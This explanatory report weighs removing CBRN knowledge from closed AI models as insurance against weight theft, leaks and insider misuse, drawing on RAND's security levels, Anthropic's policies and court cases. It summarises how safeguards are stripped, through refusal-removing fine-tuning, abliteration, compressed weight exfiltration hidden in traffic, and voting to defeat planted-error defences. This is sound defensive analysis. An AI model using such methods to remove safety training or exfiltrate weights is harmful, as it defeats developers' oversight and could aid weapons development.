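# Removing dangerous knowledge from closed AI models as insurance against stolen, leaked or misused weights

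## Why a stolen model loses its safeguards

Knowledge removal is a proposed safeguard for AI models that might help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. It changes what a model knows, whereas most safeguards control how the model answers or who can use it. The developer either keeps chosen material out of the training data or uses further training to remove it from the finished model. Researchers developed the idea mainly for models that anyone can download, because other safeguards do not give developers lasting control over those models. It may also matter for models that companies keep to themselves, since a company can lose control of its model through theft, a careless release or the actions of an employee. Removal would then work as insurance, because the developer would accept a model that is always less useful to biologists and some other users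 in return for protection if the model is stolen, leaked or misused.

### What sits in the file and what sits on the servers

A trained language model is a large file of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes weights as the mathematical parameters a model uses to process inputs and generate outputs. Training sets them through small adjustments over a very large body of text. Anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model and alter it.

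The developer of a closed-weight model, or closed model, keeps the file of weights and lets others use the model only through a chatbot or a programming interface. The developer can therefore restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what, as the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall the copies. People who download the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data they choose. Some developers of closed models offer fine-tuning as a service, without handing over the file.

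The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice among large AI developers, divides safeguards into limits on a model's knowledge, training that shapes its responses, automated detection of misuse, and control over who gets access. The first two change the model's weights, while detection and access control run on the developer's own computers. The Forum reports that developers relied more on detection and access control than on limiting knowledge because they could implement and assess those safeguards more reliably.

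Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes in detail the safeguards that run on the server side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses separate models called classifiers to screen inputs and outputs and block material useful for a CBRN weapon. More powerful classifiers review the traffic afterwards. Staff manually vet customers who may work without the blocking, and outside firms watch forums and black markets for leaked credentials and tricks that get past the safeguards. Such measures can be hard to beat. In a public contest against an earlier version of the classifiers, 339 people got past them on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, after an average of about 50 hours of work each.

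A stolen copy of a model's weights doesn't include the safeguards that the developer runs outside the model. No classifier screens the thief's prompts, and the developer has no account to suspend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, makes the same point about open models, whose users can trivially disable external filters.

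Refusal training is stored in the model's weights, so it is copied along with them. The developer trains the model on examples of declined requests, or rewards it for declining, but the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights too. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses an earlier paper's word, "wrapper", for what fine-tuning usually adds to a model whose underlying capabilities remain.

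Anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards. One way is to fine-tune the model on examples of compliance. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects the early results. Lermen and colleagues reversed the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing, and another team needed roughly a hundred examples. Another way is abliteration, which edits the weights directly. It compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, takes the average difference as a "refusal direction", and projects that direction out of the weights. According to Russinovich (2026) in *Fool's Gold*, this takes minutes on consumer hardware and requires no further training.

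*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, and every model's safeguards failed against at least one. The researchers searched over 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, and kept only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general ability. Each model's worst result was above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how usefully it complied with harmful requests. The models were small, at 8 billion parameters or fewer, and outsiders cannot run the same test on a leading closed model. It still seems fairly safe to infer that closed models share this weakness, because their developers train refusals by the same family of methods. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites a team that removed the protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, without holding the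 weights.

### Theft, leak and insider access

Weight loss means any event in which someone uses the weights outside the developer's safeguards. Theft means taking a copy without permission. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, study the typical case, in which an attacker smuggles the file out of a data centre over a network. In a leak, someone who already has the file lets it reach other people or the public internet, on purpose or by mistake. Insider access doesn't require a copy, because an employee or contractor uses the model on the company's own machines by a route that skips the public safeguards. If an employee takes the file home, that counts as theft here.

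What survives each event follows mostly from where the safeguard sits.

| Safeguard | Theft | Leak | Insider access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Absent | Absent | Absent on some internal routes |
| Account checks and withdrawal of access | Absent | Absent | Present: the employer knows its staff and can cut them off |
| Monitoring of use | Absent | Absent | May be present, as internal logs |
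| Refusal training | Present until the thief trains it away | Present until any one holder trains it away and shares the result | Present, unless the insider can reach a version without it |
| Knowledge removal | Present until the thief restores the knowledge | Present until any one holder restores it and shares the result | Present, unless the insider can reach a version with the knowledge |

The insider column is the least certain, because it depends on how a company runs its internal systems. Companies have versions of their models without refusals, which testers call "helpful-only" models. Anthropic used one as the standard for judging how much detail the contestants had extracted. An insider with access to such a version has no refusals to remove. The insider may still leave a trail in the company's logs, though, while a thief working on private hardware does not.

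Misusing a leaked model takes less skill than misusing one stolen for private use, because one competent person can strip the refusals and pass the result to everyone else. Anthropic's report judges both cases unlikely because the file is hard to steal and a widely distributed copy might be noticed and shut down. Neither reason depends on anything in the copy itself. Takedowns also have limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that hosting sites can delete an openly released model, but motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere.

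### Filtering and unlearning

Data filtering removes text on a chosen subject from the training data before the model learns from it. Developers can find this text by searching for keywords or running a classifier over the documents. If they change their minds after training, they must train the model again. They must also decide how much dual-use knowledge to remove, meaning knowledge with both beneficial and harmful uses. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which a model needs to help with vaccines. A model may also infer some of the removed knowledge from the harmless material that remains. Filtering appears to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though errors are hard to avoid in large, multilingual training sets.

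Unlearning starts from a finished model and trains it further to erase something it already knows. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, write the common form of the method as a sum to minimise:

*L*(θ) = *L*<sub>suppress</sub>(θ; forget set) + λ · *L*<sub>retain</sub>(θ; retain set)

θ stands for the weights. The first term falls as the model becomes less likely to produce the answers in the forget set, which contains the unwanted material. The second falls as the model keeps its normal behaviour on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. Neither term accounts for what happens if somebody trains the model again. Li and colleagues regard this as the central defect, because the method lowers the chance of a forbidden answer but may leave open the internal pathways through which new training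 would bring it back. Some methods fall between filtering and unlearning. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that push the unwanted knowledge away.

### The insurance argument

The case for removing knowledge from a closed model as insurance needs five premises.

1. Weights do get out. If no closed model ever leaves its developer's control, removal is all cost.
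2. The other safeguards then fail together. If some of them held, removal would add less.
3. Removed knowledge is costly to restore. The holder of a copy can train it too, so the protection is worth only as much as the recovery cost, meaning the data, computing and skill that restoration takes.
4. The knowledge is not readily available elsewhere, from another model or from a library.
5. The copy taken is the one without the knowledge.

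Classifiers, account checks and monitoring that all run on the same servers fail together against someone who has a copy of the model's weights, because that person can run the model elsewhere. Developers commonly defend imperfect safeguards by pointing to the number of layers, but this defense assumes that an attacker has to beat the layers one after another.

In measurements so far, dangerous knowledge has been harder to restore after filtering than after unlearning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues were more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after training. But the absence of knowledge does not guarantee slow recovery, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove for specific definitions of information and recovery in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify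 Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They define recovery time as the number of training updates an attacker needs to bring the model's error on the target data below a set level. Information is the statistical dependence between the excluded data and the weights, which complete filtering reduces to zero. A network can compute exactly the same function with some weights scaled up and others scaled down in proportion, but the scaling changes how much each update alters that function. Two models can therefore give identical outputs, contain equally little information about the excluded data, and recover at different speeds. The proof includes a model with zero information that recovers in one update.

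That model is artificial. It disproves a guarantee but doesn't show that recovery is easy in general. Rosati and colleagues also report a practical result: rescaling closed nearly all the gap in training accuracy between a real filtered model and its unfiltered twin. Measuring how hard recovery is therefore requires testing the best attack anyone can find, and a low score on a knowledge test at release is weak evidence that recovery is hard.

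The Frontier Model Forum observes that a user can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt, without any training. A thief who has the right documents can paste them in and have the model reason over them. How much capability this restores probably depends on whether the model lacks a handful of facts or judgment built up over years of laboratory work.

How long removing the knowledge protects against theft depends partly on how soon open models catch up. The Singapore Consensus puts open models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months for cyber capabilities. Neither figure is specific to weapons biology. If the open models that catch up still contain the knowledge, a thief gains little by stealing a closed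 model of the same strength, and having removed the knowledge from that model no longer offers much protection. Removing it from each stronger closed model would offer protection again until open models caught up.

A company that filters its main product may keep an unfiltered version for vetted scientists, and a thief who could choose between them would take the unfiltered one.

### Other safeguards inside the weights

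A stolen or leaked copy of a model's weights includes any safeguards built into them. Knowledge removal is one such safeguard, and researchers have tried to build others.

Some researchers train the model to resist tampering. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make harmful and harmless prompts look alike along the refusal direction, which leaves little difference for abliteration to find. Their method ranked first overall against six published defences on eight models, but they did not test it against harmful fine-tuning, which a thief could also use. To block fine-tuning, Li and colleagues identify the internal units that forbidden material would train and push them into a range where they respond so weakly that almost no training signal passes through. In their experiments, this resisted later learning better than ordinary unlearning did.

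Both results come from the inventors' own tests, and such tests have often proved unreliable. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models, including five with published defences, and at least one attack defeated each of those five. They also cite a review that found papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, while the best defences withstood only several hundred when other teams attacked them.

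Russinovich assumes the attack will succeed and corrupts the answers the attacker gets. He trains the model under a simulated abliteration so that, once someone removes its refusals, it gives fluent answers with a critical element wrong. This behaviour stays largely dormant until then. Seven of eight models met his criteria. After the attack, 51 to 90% of their answers to dangerous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than in attacked models without the defence. An attacker can counter this by asking many times and taking a vote on each element of the answer. With 64 attempts per question, voting recovered a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the questions on one model and 62.5% on another.

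Russinovich's defence also assumes that the attacker cannot get the original model, which gives true answers. That is reasonable for an open release if the developer never publishes the original. But a closed developer would have both versions in-house, perhaps on the same systems, and a thief who reached the original would get the true answers. The defence therefore depends on the fifth premise of the insurance argument as much as removal does.

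Hardened refusals and planted errors leave the true knowledge in the model file, so whoever holds the file has to extract it. After successful removal, the holder has to bring the knowledge in from elsewhere, which takes suitable text as well as computing. This is the main reason to expect removal to last longer, though the advantage is smaller where the text is easy to find. A developer could also use several of these methods at once. Russinovich suggests combining false answers with filtering, and notes that filtering cannot help a model that has already finished training.

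## How likely theft is: RAND's 2024 study and the record since

Removing knowledge from a model is useful as insurance against theft only if thieves can get the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), published by the American nonprofit research organisation RAND, examines how they might do so and what it would take to stop them. Anthropic now states some of its security goals on RAND's scale. The study estimates how likely a given kind of attack is to work if a given kind of attacker tries it, but it gives no yearly probability of theft.

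### How RAND built its estimates

The researchers interviewed 32 people. Fourteen worked at leading AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff. The rest were government security specialists, security experts from industry, independent AI experts who had worked at leading developers, and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and the published literature to list 38 attack routes. They included a route if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

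Many of the routes are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a software flaw or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Attackers can also compromise a supplier, get into the building, bribe or blackmail staff, or get an accomplice hired. A few routes are specific to AI, including copying a model through its outputs, which requires no access to the file. RAND stresses that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a company that guards its main servers well may still lose the weights through a less secure copy.

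The researchers then sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that would probably stop an attacker of that class.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
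| OC2 | Professional looking for an easy target | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months; an insider has fewer resources but much more access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | State agency on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Leading state on a top-priority operation | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

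RAND put insiders and criminal gangs together in OC3 because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap. The top two classes, OC4 and OC5, differ partly in how many operations they cover. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the few they care about most.

For every pairing of route and class, the experts scored the chance of success from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). The researchers showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and some gave remarks or ranges instead of numbers, so the final scores are the researchers' summary of opinion and not a calculated average. Three of the 38 rows show the range:

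| Attack route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting into a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

No route in the table scores 4 or more for amateurs. Two do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. Eight routes have the minimum score for every class up to OC3 and a higher one for OC4. They include armed break-ins, getting an accomplice hired, and reading secrets from the signals that equipment gives off. A company could therefore be secure against every criminal group and still be vulnerable to a state willing to use these routes.

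The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical intrusion, suppliers, human agents and what states can do, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers most likely to succeed.

### From scores to a chance of theft

Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 security, and leading AI developers should be better defended than that. The researchers also counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. A score of 5 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance of losing the weights. An attack that needed four independent steps, each with a 70% chance of working, would succeed about 24% of the time.

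The number of attempts pushes the other way. Suppose that a developer faces *n* serious attempts in a year and that each has the same independent chance *q* of ending with a usable copy in the attacker's hands. The chance of at least one theft is then

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *q* were 2%, ten attempts would give a yearly chance of about 18%, and fifty would give about 64%. These inputs are illustrative. The RAND study gives neither the number of attempts nor the chance that a complete attack would succeed against a particular developer, so a yearly figure derived from it would depend almost entirely on the values assumed for both.

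Nevo and colleagues give reasons why their scores may be too low. National security experts told them that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a count of publicly known attacks would miss most of them. States also reuse tools and access they have already paid for. A new software flaw may cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to find or buy, but using it on one more target costs much less.

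RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), which extends the framework from weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model, gives a reason to adjust in the other direction. The measures at the lower levels are close to industry best practice, and RAND thinks most leading developers might already be implementing them. If so, amateurs and opportunists would find theft harder than the 2024 scores imply. The report also points to the theft of training methods, which knowledge removal doesn't protect against. A rival that steals them can build its own model and leave the dangerous material in the training data.

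### What it takes to stop each class

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of ordinary good practice: prompt software updates, strong authentication, encrypted storage and a limited number of monitored copies of the weights. SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

SL3 is the first level meant to stop them. The developer cuts the number of people with access and lets them work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. An attacker must also get through two independent layers of security to reach the weights. SL4 requires four layers. At critical points, the developer relies on hardware instead of ordinary software to limit how fast data can leave. It also uses confidential computing, where available, to protect the weights while the processor is working on them.

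SL5 calls for eight independent layers and for keeping the weights on a completely isolated network, except when the model is serving customers. The main difficulty is securing the weights during that exception, because a commercial model has to answer requests from the internet. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Developing the missing measures might take around five years.

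Even this was a compromise between experts who fundamentally disagreed. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others thought unnecessary or impractical. This matters for knowledge removal because removal is most useful where security is weakest. According to RAND, developers can use existing measures to make theft difficult for criminals, but they cannot yet make it difficult for a leading state's top-priority operations.

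### What Anthropic covers and what it leaves out

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes ASL-3, the security standard that the company adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's SL3. It aims to prevent theft by hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and ordinary employees, as well as by state programmes that attack many targets at once with known techniques.

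It does not aim to stop a state that targets Anthropic in particular, or the roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown software flaws. It also excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened that exclusion in the same month, before which the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

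ASL-3 looks roughly comparable to SL3 against outside attackers, but Anthropic claims less for it against insiders. RAND's example of an insider in OC3 is a senior member of the research team, who may well be able to request access to the weights. Anthropic's controls still apply to such people. An employee who wants access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires after a limited time. Anthropic does not claim that these controls would be enough to stop someone determined to get round them.

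Anthropic said it left out targeted state attacks because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase those attackers' ability to do harm. This is partly persuasive, since a state with a weapons programme employs its own biologists and may have little to learn from a chatbot. But the argument doesn't cover a state that passes its stolen copy on, or guards it badly and loses it to someone else. It also doesn't obviously apply to an employee acting alone, whom Anthropic excludes in a footnote.

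Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from April 2, separates what the company promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon, Anthropic promises to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that could help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than COVID-19, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses. It recommends much stricter protections to the industry for this second group of models, which would probably mean security roughly in line with RAND's SL4.

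Anthropic says that it cannot commit to this recommendation alone. It argues that if one careful company stopped to build better defences while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protection would set the pace. Some of its commitments apply only if it can be confident that competitors are doing the same. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, this approach replaced a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next capability level.

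Even the recommended security level leaves a gap. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic wants developers to show that theft of their weights would not help anyone cause a catastrophe, including groups backed by the most capable states. It suggests that SL4 would be about right for this. But under RAND's definitions, SL4 stops most of a leading state's standard operations, while stopping its top-priority operations takes SL5, and stealing a frontier model might well be a top priority. Anthropic narrows the gap somewhat by basing the requirement on attackers outside a credible safety regime, so states that had joined one would not count as threats to each other's models.

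The same policy includes a plan for "moonshot" research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that work on two such projects had begun by April 2026. The need for this research is consistent with RAND's view that nobody yet has a defence against such attackers. According to Anthropic's list of updates, the policy has since changed, with Version 3.3 in May revising the definition of the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8.

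Legal duties have so far centred on disclosure, at least as Anthropic describes them. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which names well-resourced states among the threats to weights, notes that California and New York already require developers to publish a safety framework. A duty to publish lets outsiders see what a company has promised, but it does not require the company to reach SL3 or SL4. A June 2026 legislative proposal from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. If a law adopted that definition and required developers to report such incidents, estimates of theft would depend less on what happens to become public.

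### Getting the file out of the building

An attacker who reaches a frontier model's weights still has to move terabytes of data. This gives the defender an advantage that a company guarding passwords or customer records doesn't have. Anthropic's ASL-3 measures therefore restrict how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. In 2025, Anthropic called these controls preliminary and hoped eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would have great difficulty getting all the weights out before someone noticed.

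Brown and colleagues studied how far compression weakens that defence. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed version to work straight away. A thief can compress the model much further and repair the damage afterwards with more training on private hardware.

The researchers cut the storage for a model with 1.5 billion weights from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, about a fourteenth of the original size. They then repaired the model by training it on one billion tokens (word fragments) of text, around 0.01% of the amount used in its original training. The repaired model scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 56.5% for the original.

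The result was worse for a larger model, with seven billion weights. Its score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, and to 65.5% at about 3 bits. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this model got only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues still suspect that large models are easier to compress. They point to a 70-billion-weight model that might shrink 160-fold, but they measured how closely its compressed numbers matched the originals and did not fully test what the model could still do. This evidence makes it plausible that a frontier model could be compressed to a fourteenth of its size, but the more extreme figures remain speculative.

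The time needed to move the file follows from a simple formula:

*T* = *M* × *c* / *R*

*M* is the size of the model in bits, *c* is the fraction left after compression, and *R* is the rate at which data leaves. Brown and colleagues consider a model with 1.8 trillion weights at 16 bits each, or 3.6 terabytes. Over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second, the full file would take eight hours to copy, and a version compressed to a fourteenth of that size would take 34 minutes. Compression hardly matters here, since either transfer could finish within a working day.

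Compression matters when the attacker has to hide the transfer inside a service's normal traffic. Under Brown and colleagues' assumptions, an attacker could hide up to about 56 kilobits per second in the traffic of a text-only service, and up to about 2.8 megabits per second if the service also produces images. They also assume that the defender has a 0.1% chance of detecting the attack on any given day, so the chance of finishing a transfer lasting *T* days unnoticed is 0.999<sup>*T*</sup>. The table applies their formula to the full file, to the file compressed by the ratio they achieved on the small model, and to the file compressed 32-fold, the ratio they assume for a large model.

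| Hidden flow | Full file | One fourteenth | One thirty-second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 kilobits per second | 6,000 days (0.2% unnoticed) | 430 days (65%) | 188 days (83%) |
| 2.8 megabits per second | 118 days (89%) | 8 days (99%) | 4 days (over 99%) |

The results depend heavily on the detection rate, which is a guess, as the researchers more or less admit. At 1% a day, the chance of completing the 188-day transfer unnoticed falls from 83% to 15%, while the four-day transfer would still succeed about 96% of the time. The model also keeps the daily chance of detection fixed however much data the attacker moves, which favors an attacker who moves it quickly.

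All of this assumes that the attacker has already broken into the server and reached unencrypted weights. Brown and colleagues show only that one late step in a theft may be easier than defenders hoped. They do not estimate how often attackers get that far, so their success rates do not measure the chance of theft.

They also tested defences. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the attacker's cost by only 3 to 10%. A hidden signature in the weights, recording where and when a copy originated, took few resources to add and survived ordinary fine-tuning, though they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. Such a signature could help a company trace a stolen copy but wouldn't stop anyone from using it.

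A thief who compresses a model this heavily must be able to retrain it to repair the damage, so they already have the hardware and much of the skill needed to try restoring removed knowledge. They could probably add biology texts to the same training.

### Break-ins and leaks so far

RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It relies on news reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both are described as leaks, so they are better evidence of the danger of sharing a file than of anyone's ability to break into a guarded server.

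International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a more recent case, in which researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI actually got into OpenAI's systems, with Claude's help and without hostile intent. They began on July 23 with a flaw connected to Discourse, an outside company's product, then gained access to an employee's ChatGPT account and eventually reached OpenAI's internal GitHub environment, where the company keeps private code. OpenAI fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected login sessions and paid a $6,500 bounty.

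International Business Times describes access to code, which would be a step towards the weights but not a copy of them. The researchers did succeed in using several of RAND's routes in sequence against a leading developer, going from a supplier's product to an employee's account and then to internal systems. In RAND's table, attacks through outside products and services score 2 for a lone professional and 4 for a criminal syndicate. Those scores assume a company with basic security, and OpenAI presumably has better.

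Claude's part in the attack may matter more for future estimates. RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and scored what each could do in 2024. If an AI model lets one skilled person do the work of several, an attacker with an OC2 budget may succeed at things the experts expected only from OC3. Nevo and colleagues marked social engineering, password cracking and all the AI-specific routes as likely to change quickly. Defenders have the same tools, and Anthropic was already using Claude in 2025 to help review routine changes to its code. One successful test doesn't show which side gains more, but it suggests that the 2024 scores for weaker attackers may be out of date.

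### Which thieves the insurance is for

The attackers most able to steal weights are probably not the ones knowledge removal would hinder most. A leading state has a good chance of succeeding with most of RAND's 38 attack routes, but it can also hire virologists and train a stolen model on whatever data it likes. A small group with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology would be hindered far more if the model lacked the dangerous material, but it is unlikely to get past even SL3 security by itself.

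Removal is therefore most useful against thieves between these extremes, and in thefts where the weights later pass to someone else. A criminal syndicate might steal a model for money and sell copies to any buyer. An insider might have full access to the weights but no training in biology. A state might take a model for commercial or military reasons and then lose control of it. In each case the weights could reach people who need the removed knowledge and cannot easily restore it. Estimating how much the insurance is worth would require a separate yearly probability for each kind of theft, and no one has a good figure even for theft overall.

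## Insider access: the 2026 OpenAI case and earlier prosecutions

An employee of an AI company is already inside many of the defences that an outside thief has to break, and may be able to misuse a model without taking anything. Court cases are the most detailed public record of what insiders at these companies have done or been accused of doing. In the two American prosecutions described here, the government did not accuse anyone of taking a model's weights.

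### The recording device at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with one count of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to start on January 20, 2027, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026).

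The complaint alleges that Alfozan hid a recorder in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog post summarising the Justice Department's press release, gives the sequence of events. OpenAI staff found the device on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television. The company concluded that someone had installed it around September 28 and that its contents were encrypted. On October 5, Alfozan allegedly entered the room and appeared to look behind the television. That day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, ID and a similar device. A photo caption in KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) says October 5 camera footage shows him planting a recorder, but OpenAI had found the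 first one five days earlier.

Prosecutors have since said they found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, many of which touched on possible trade secrets. Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026) quotes this from a CNBC report. If prosecutors are right about those dates and OpenAI is right about when the device was installed, much of the recording happened before that and went unnoticed for weeks.

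OpenAI says that no model weights, source code or customer data left the company, as Constantin (2026) reports in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*. Nothing in the charge contradicts this. Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with espionage, and in the material they released in October, they did not allege a motive or say that a foreign government had directed him.

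The hearings so far have mostly been about whether Alfozan would flee. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first held him without bail, after the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bond. On November 24 Tse allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors answered that their investigation was not finished. The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, citing his contacts with Saudi officials. KQED reported that a judge would hear the request on December 3.

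If the allegations are true, an engineer spent weeks recording confidential conversations at a leading developer. Such recordings could expose training methods, which knowledge removal does not protect. They could also help somebody plan a theft by revealing where the weights are or who approves access to them. But recording a meeting is very different from getting terabytes off a guarded server. Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* describes Alfozan as a product team engineer, and we can't tell from that title whether he could reach any weights. The case is therefore weak evidence about the chance that a developer will lose its weights, even if the jury convicts him.

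### Google and xAI

In March 2024 the US Justice Department announced an indictment accusing Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, of moving trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese AI companies. The secrets concerned the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large models. Prosecutors said that for about a year he pasted text from Google's files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

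Ding's method would not work for a frontier model, whose weights fill terabytes and can't be pasted into notes. Limits on how fast data can leave a server might stop an employee from copying the weights, but not from copying design documents a few pages at a time. Ding's conviction shows that an insider can take valuable secrets from a large, well-defended company for months, but not whether he could have taken a model.

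In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, filed a civil suit against a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its technology before leaving for a job at OpenAI. Early in the case, a judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Such an order protects the company during the dispute but does not decide whether the accusation is true.

Three cases can't show how often insiders steal, because they include only people whose employers noticed something and made it public. They are slightly better evidence of motive. Ding had ties to rival companies and the xAI engineer was moving to one, so the material would have been useful for building AI. Neither case involved someone who wanted a model's help with a weapon. An insider who did want that might not need to take the model out of the company.

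### Copying the weights

An employee who copies the weights and runs them at home loses access to the company's hardware, but many AI engineers already know how to fine-tune a model. To restore the removed knowledge, they would mostly need hardware, suitable text, and enough knowledge of biology to choose the text and judge the model's answers. Removal would probably hinder an engineer with no scientific training more than a biologist on the company's safety team, who might know exactly what is missing.

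Insiders are also more likely to know which file to take, because they can look up which version of the model still has the dangerous knowledge. An outside attacker with only brief access to a server may take whatever is there.

This gives filtering an advantage over unlearning, regardless of how well each resists fine-tuning. A developer that uses unlearning must hold a model with the dangerous knowledge for at least a while. Developers routinely save copies during training, called checkpoints, in case a run fails or they want to compare versions. An insider who finds a checkpoint from before the unlearning gets the dangerous knowledge without having to restore it. A developer that filters the data before training never creates such a checkpoint, unless it also trains an unfiltered model. One that relies on unlearning would have to delete the earlier copies, including backups, or guard them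 more strictly than the product.

### Using a version without refusals

Refusal training comes late in a model's development, so every developer that does it has, at some point, a version of the model from before that training. Developers also have reasons to make helpful-only versions on purpose.

Developers use helpful-only models mainly to measure what a model can do without refusals, since a thief could strip those out. If a tester asks about a dangerous pathogen and the model declines, the tester learns that the refusal worked but very little about what the model knows. Helpful-only models are also useful for writing the sample questions and answers used to train classifiers to recognise dangerous requests.

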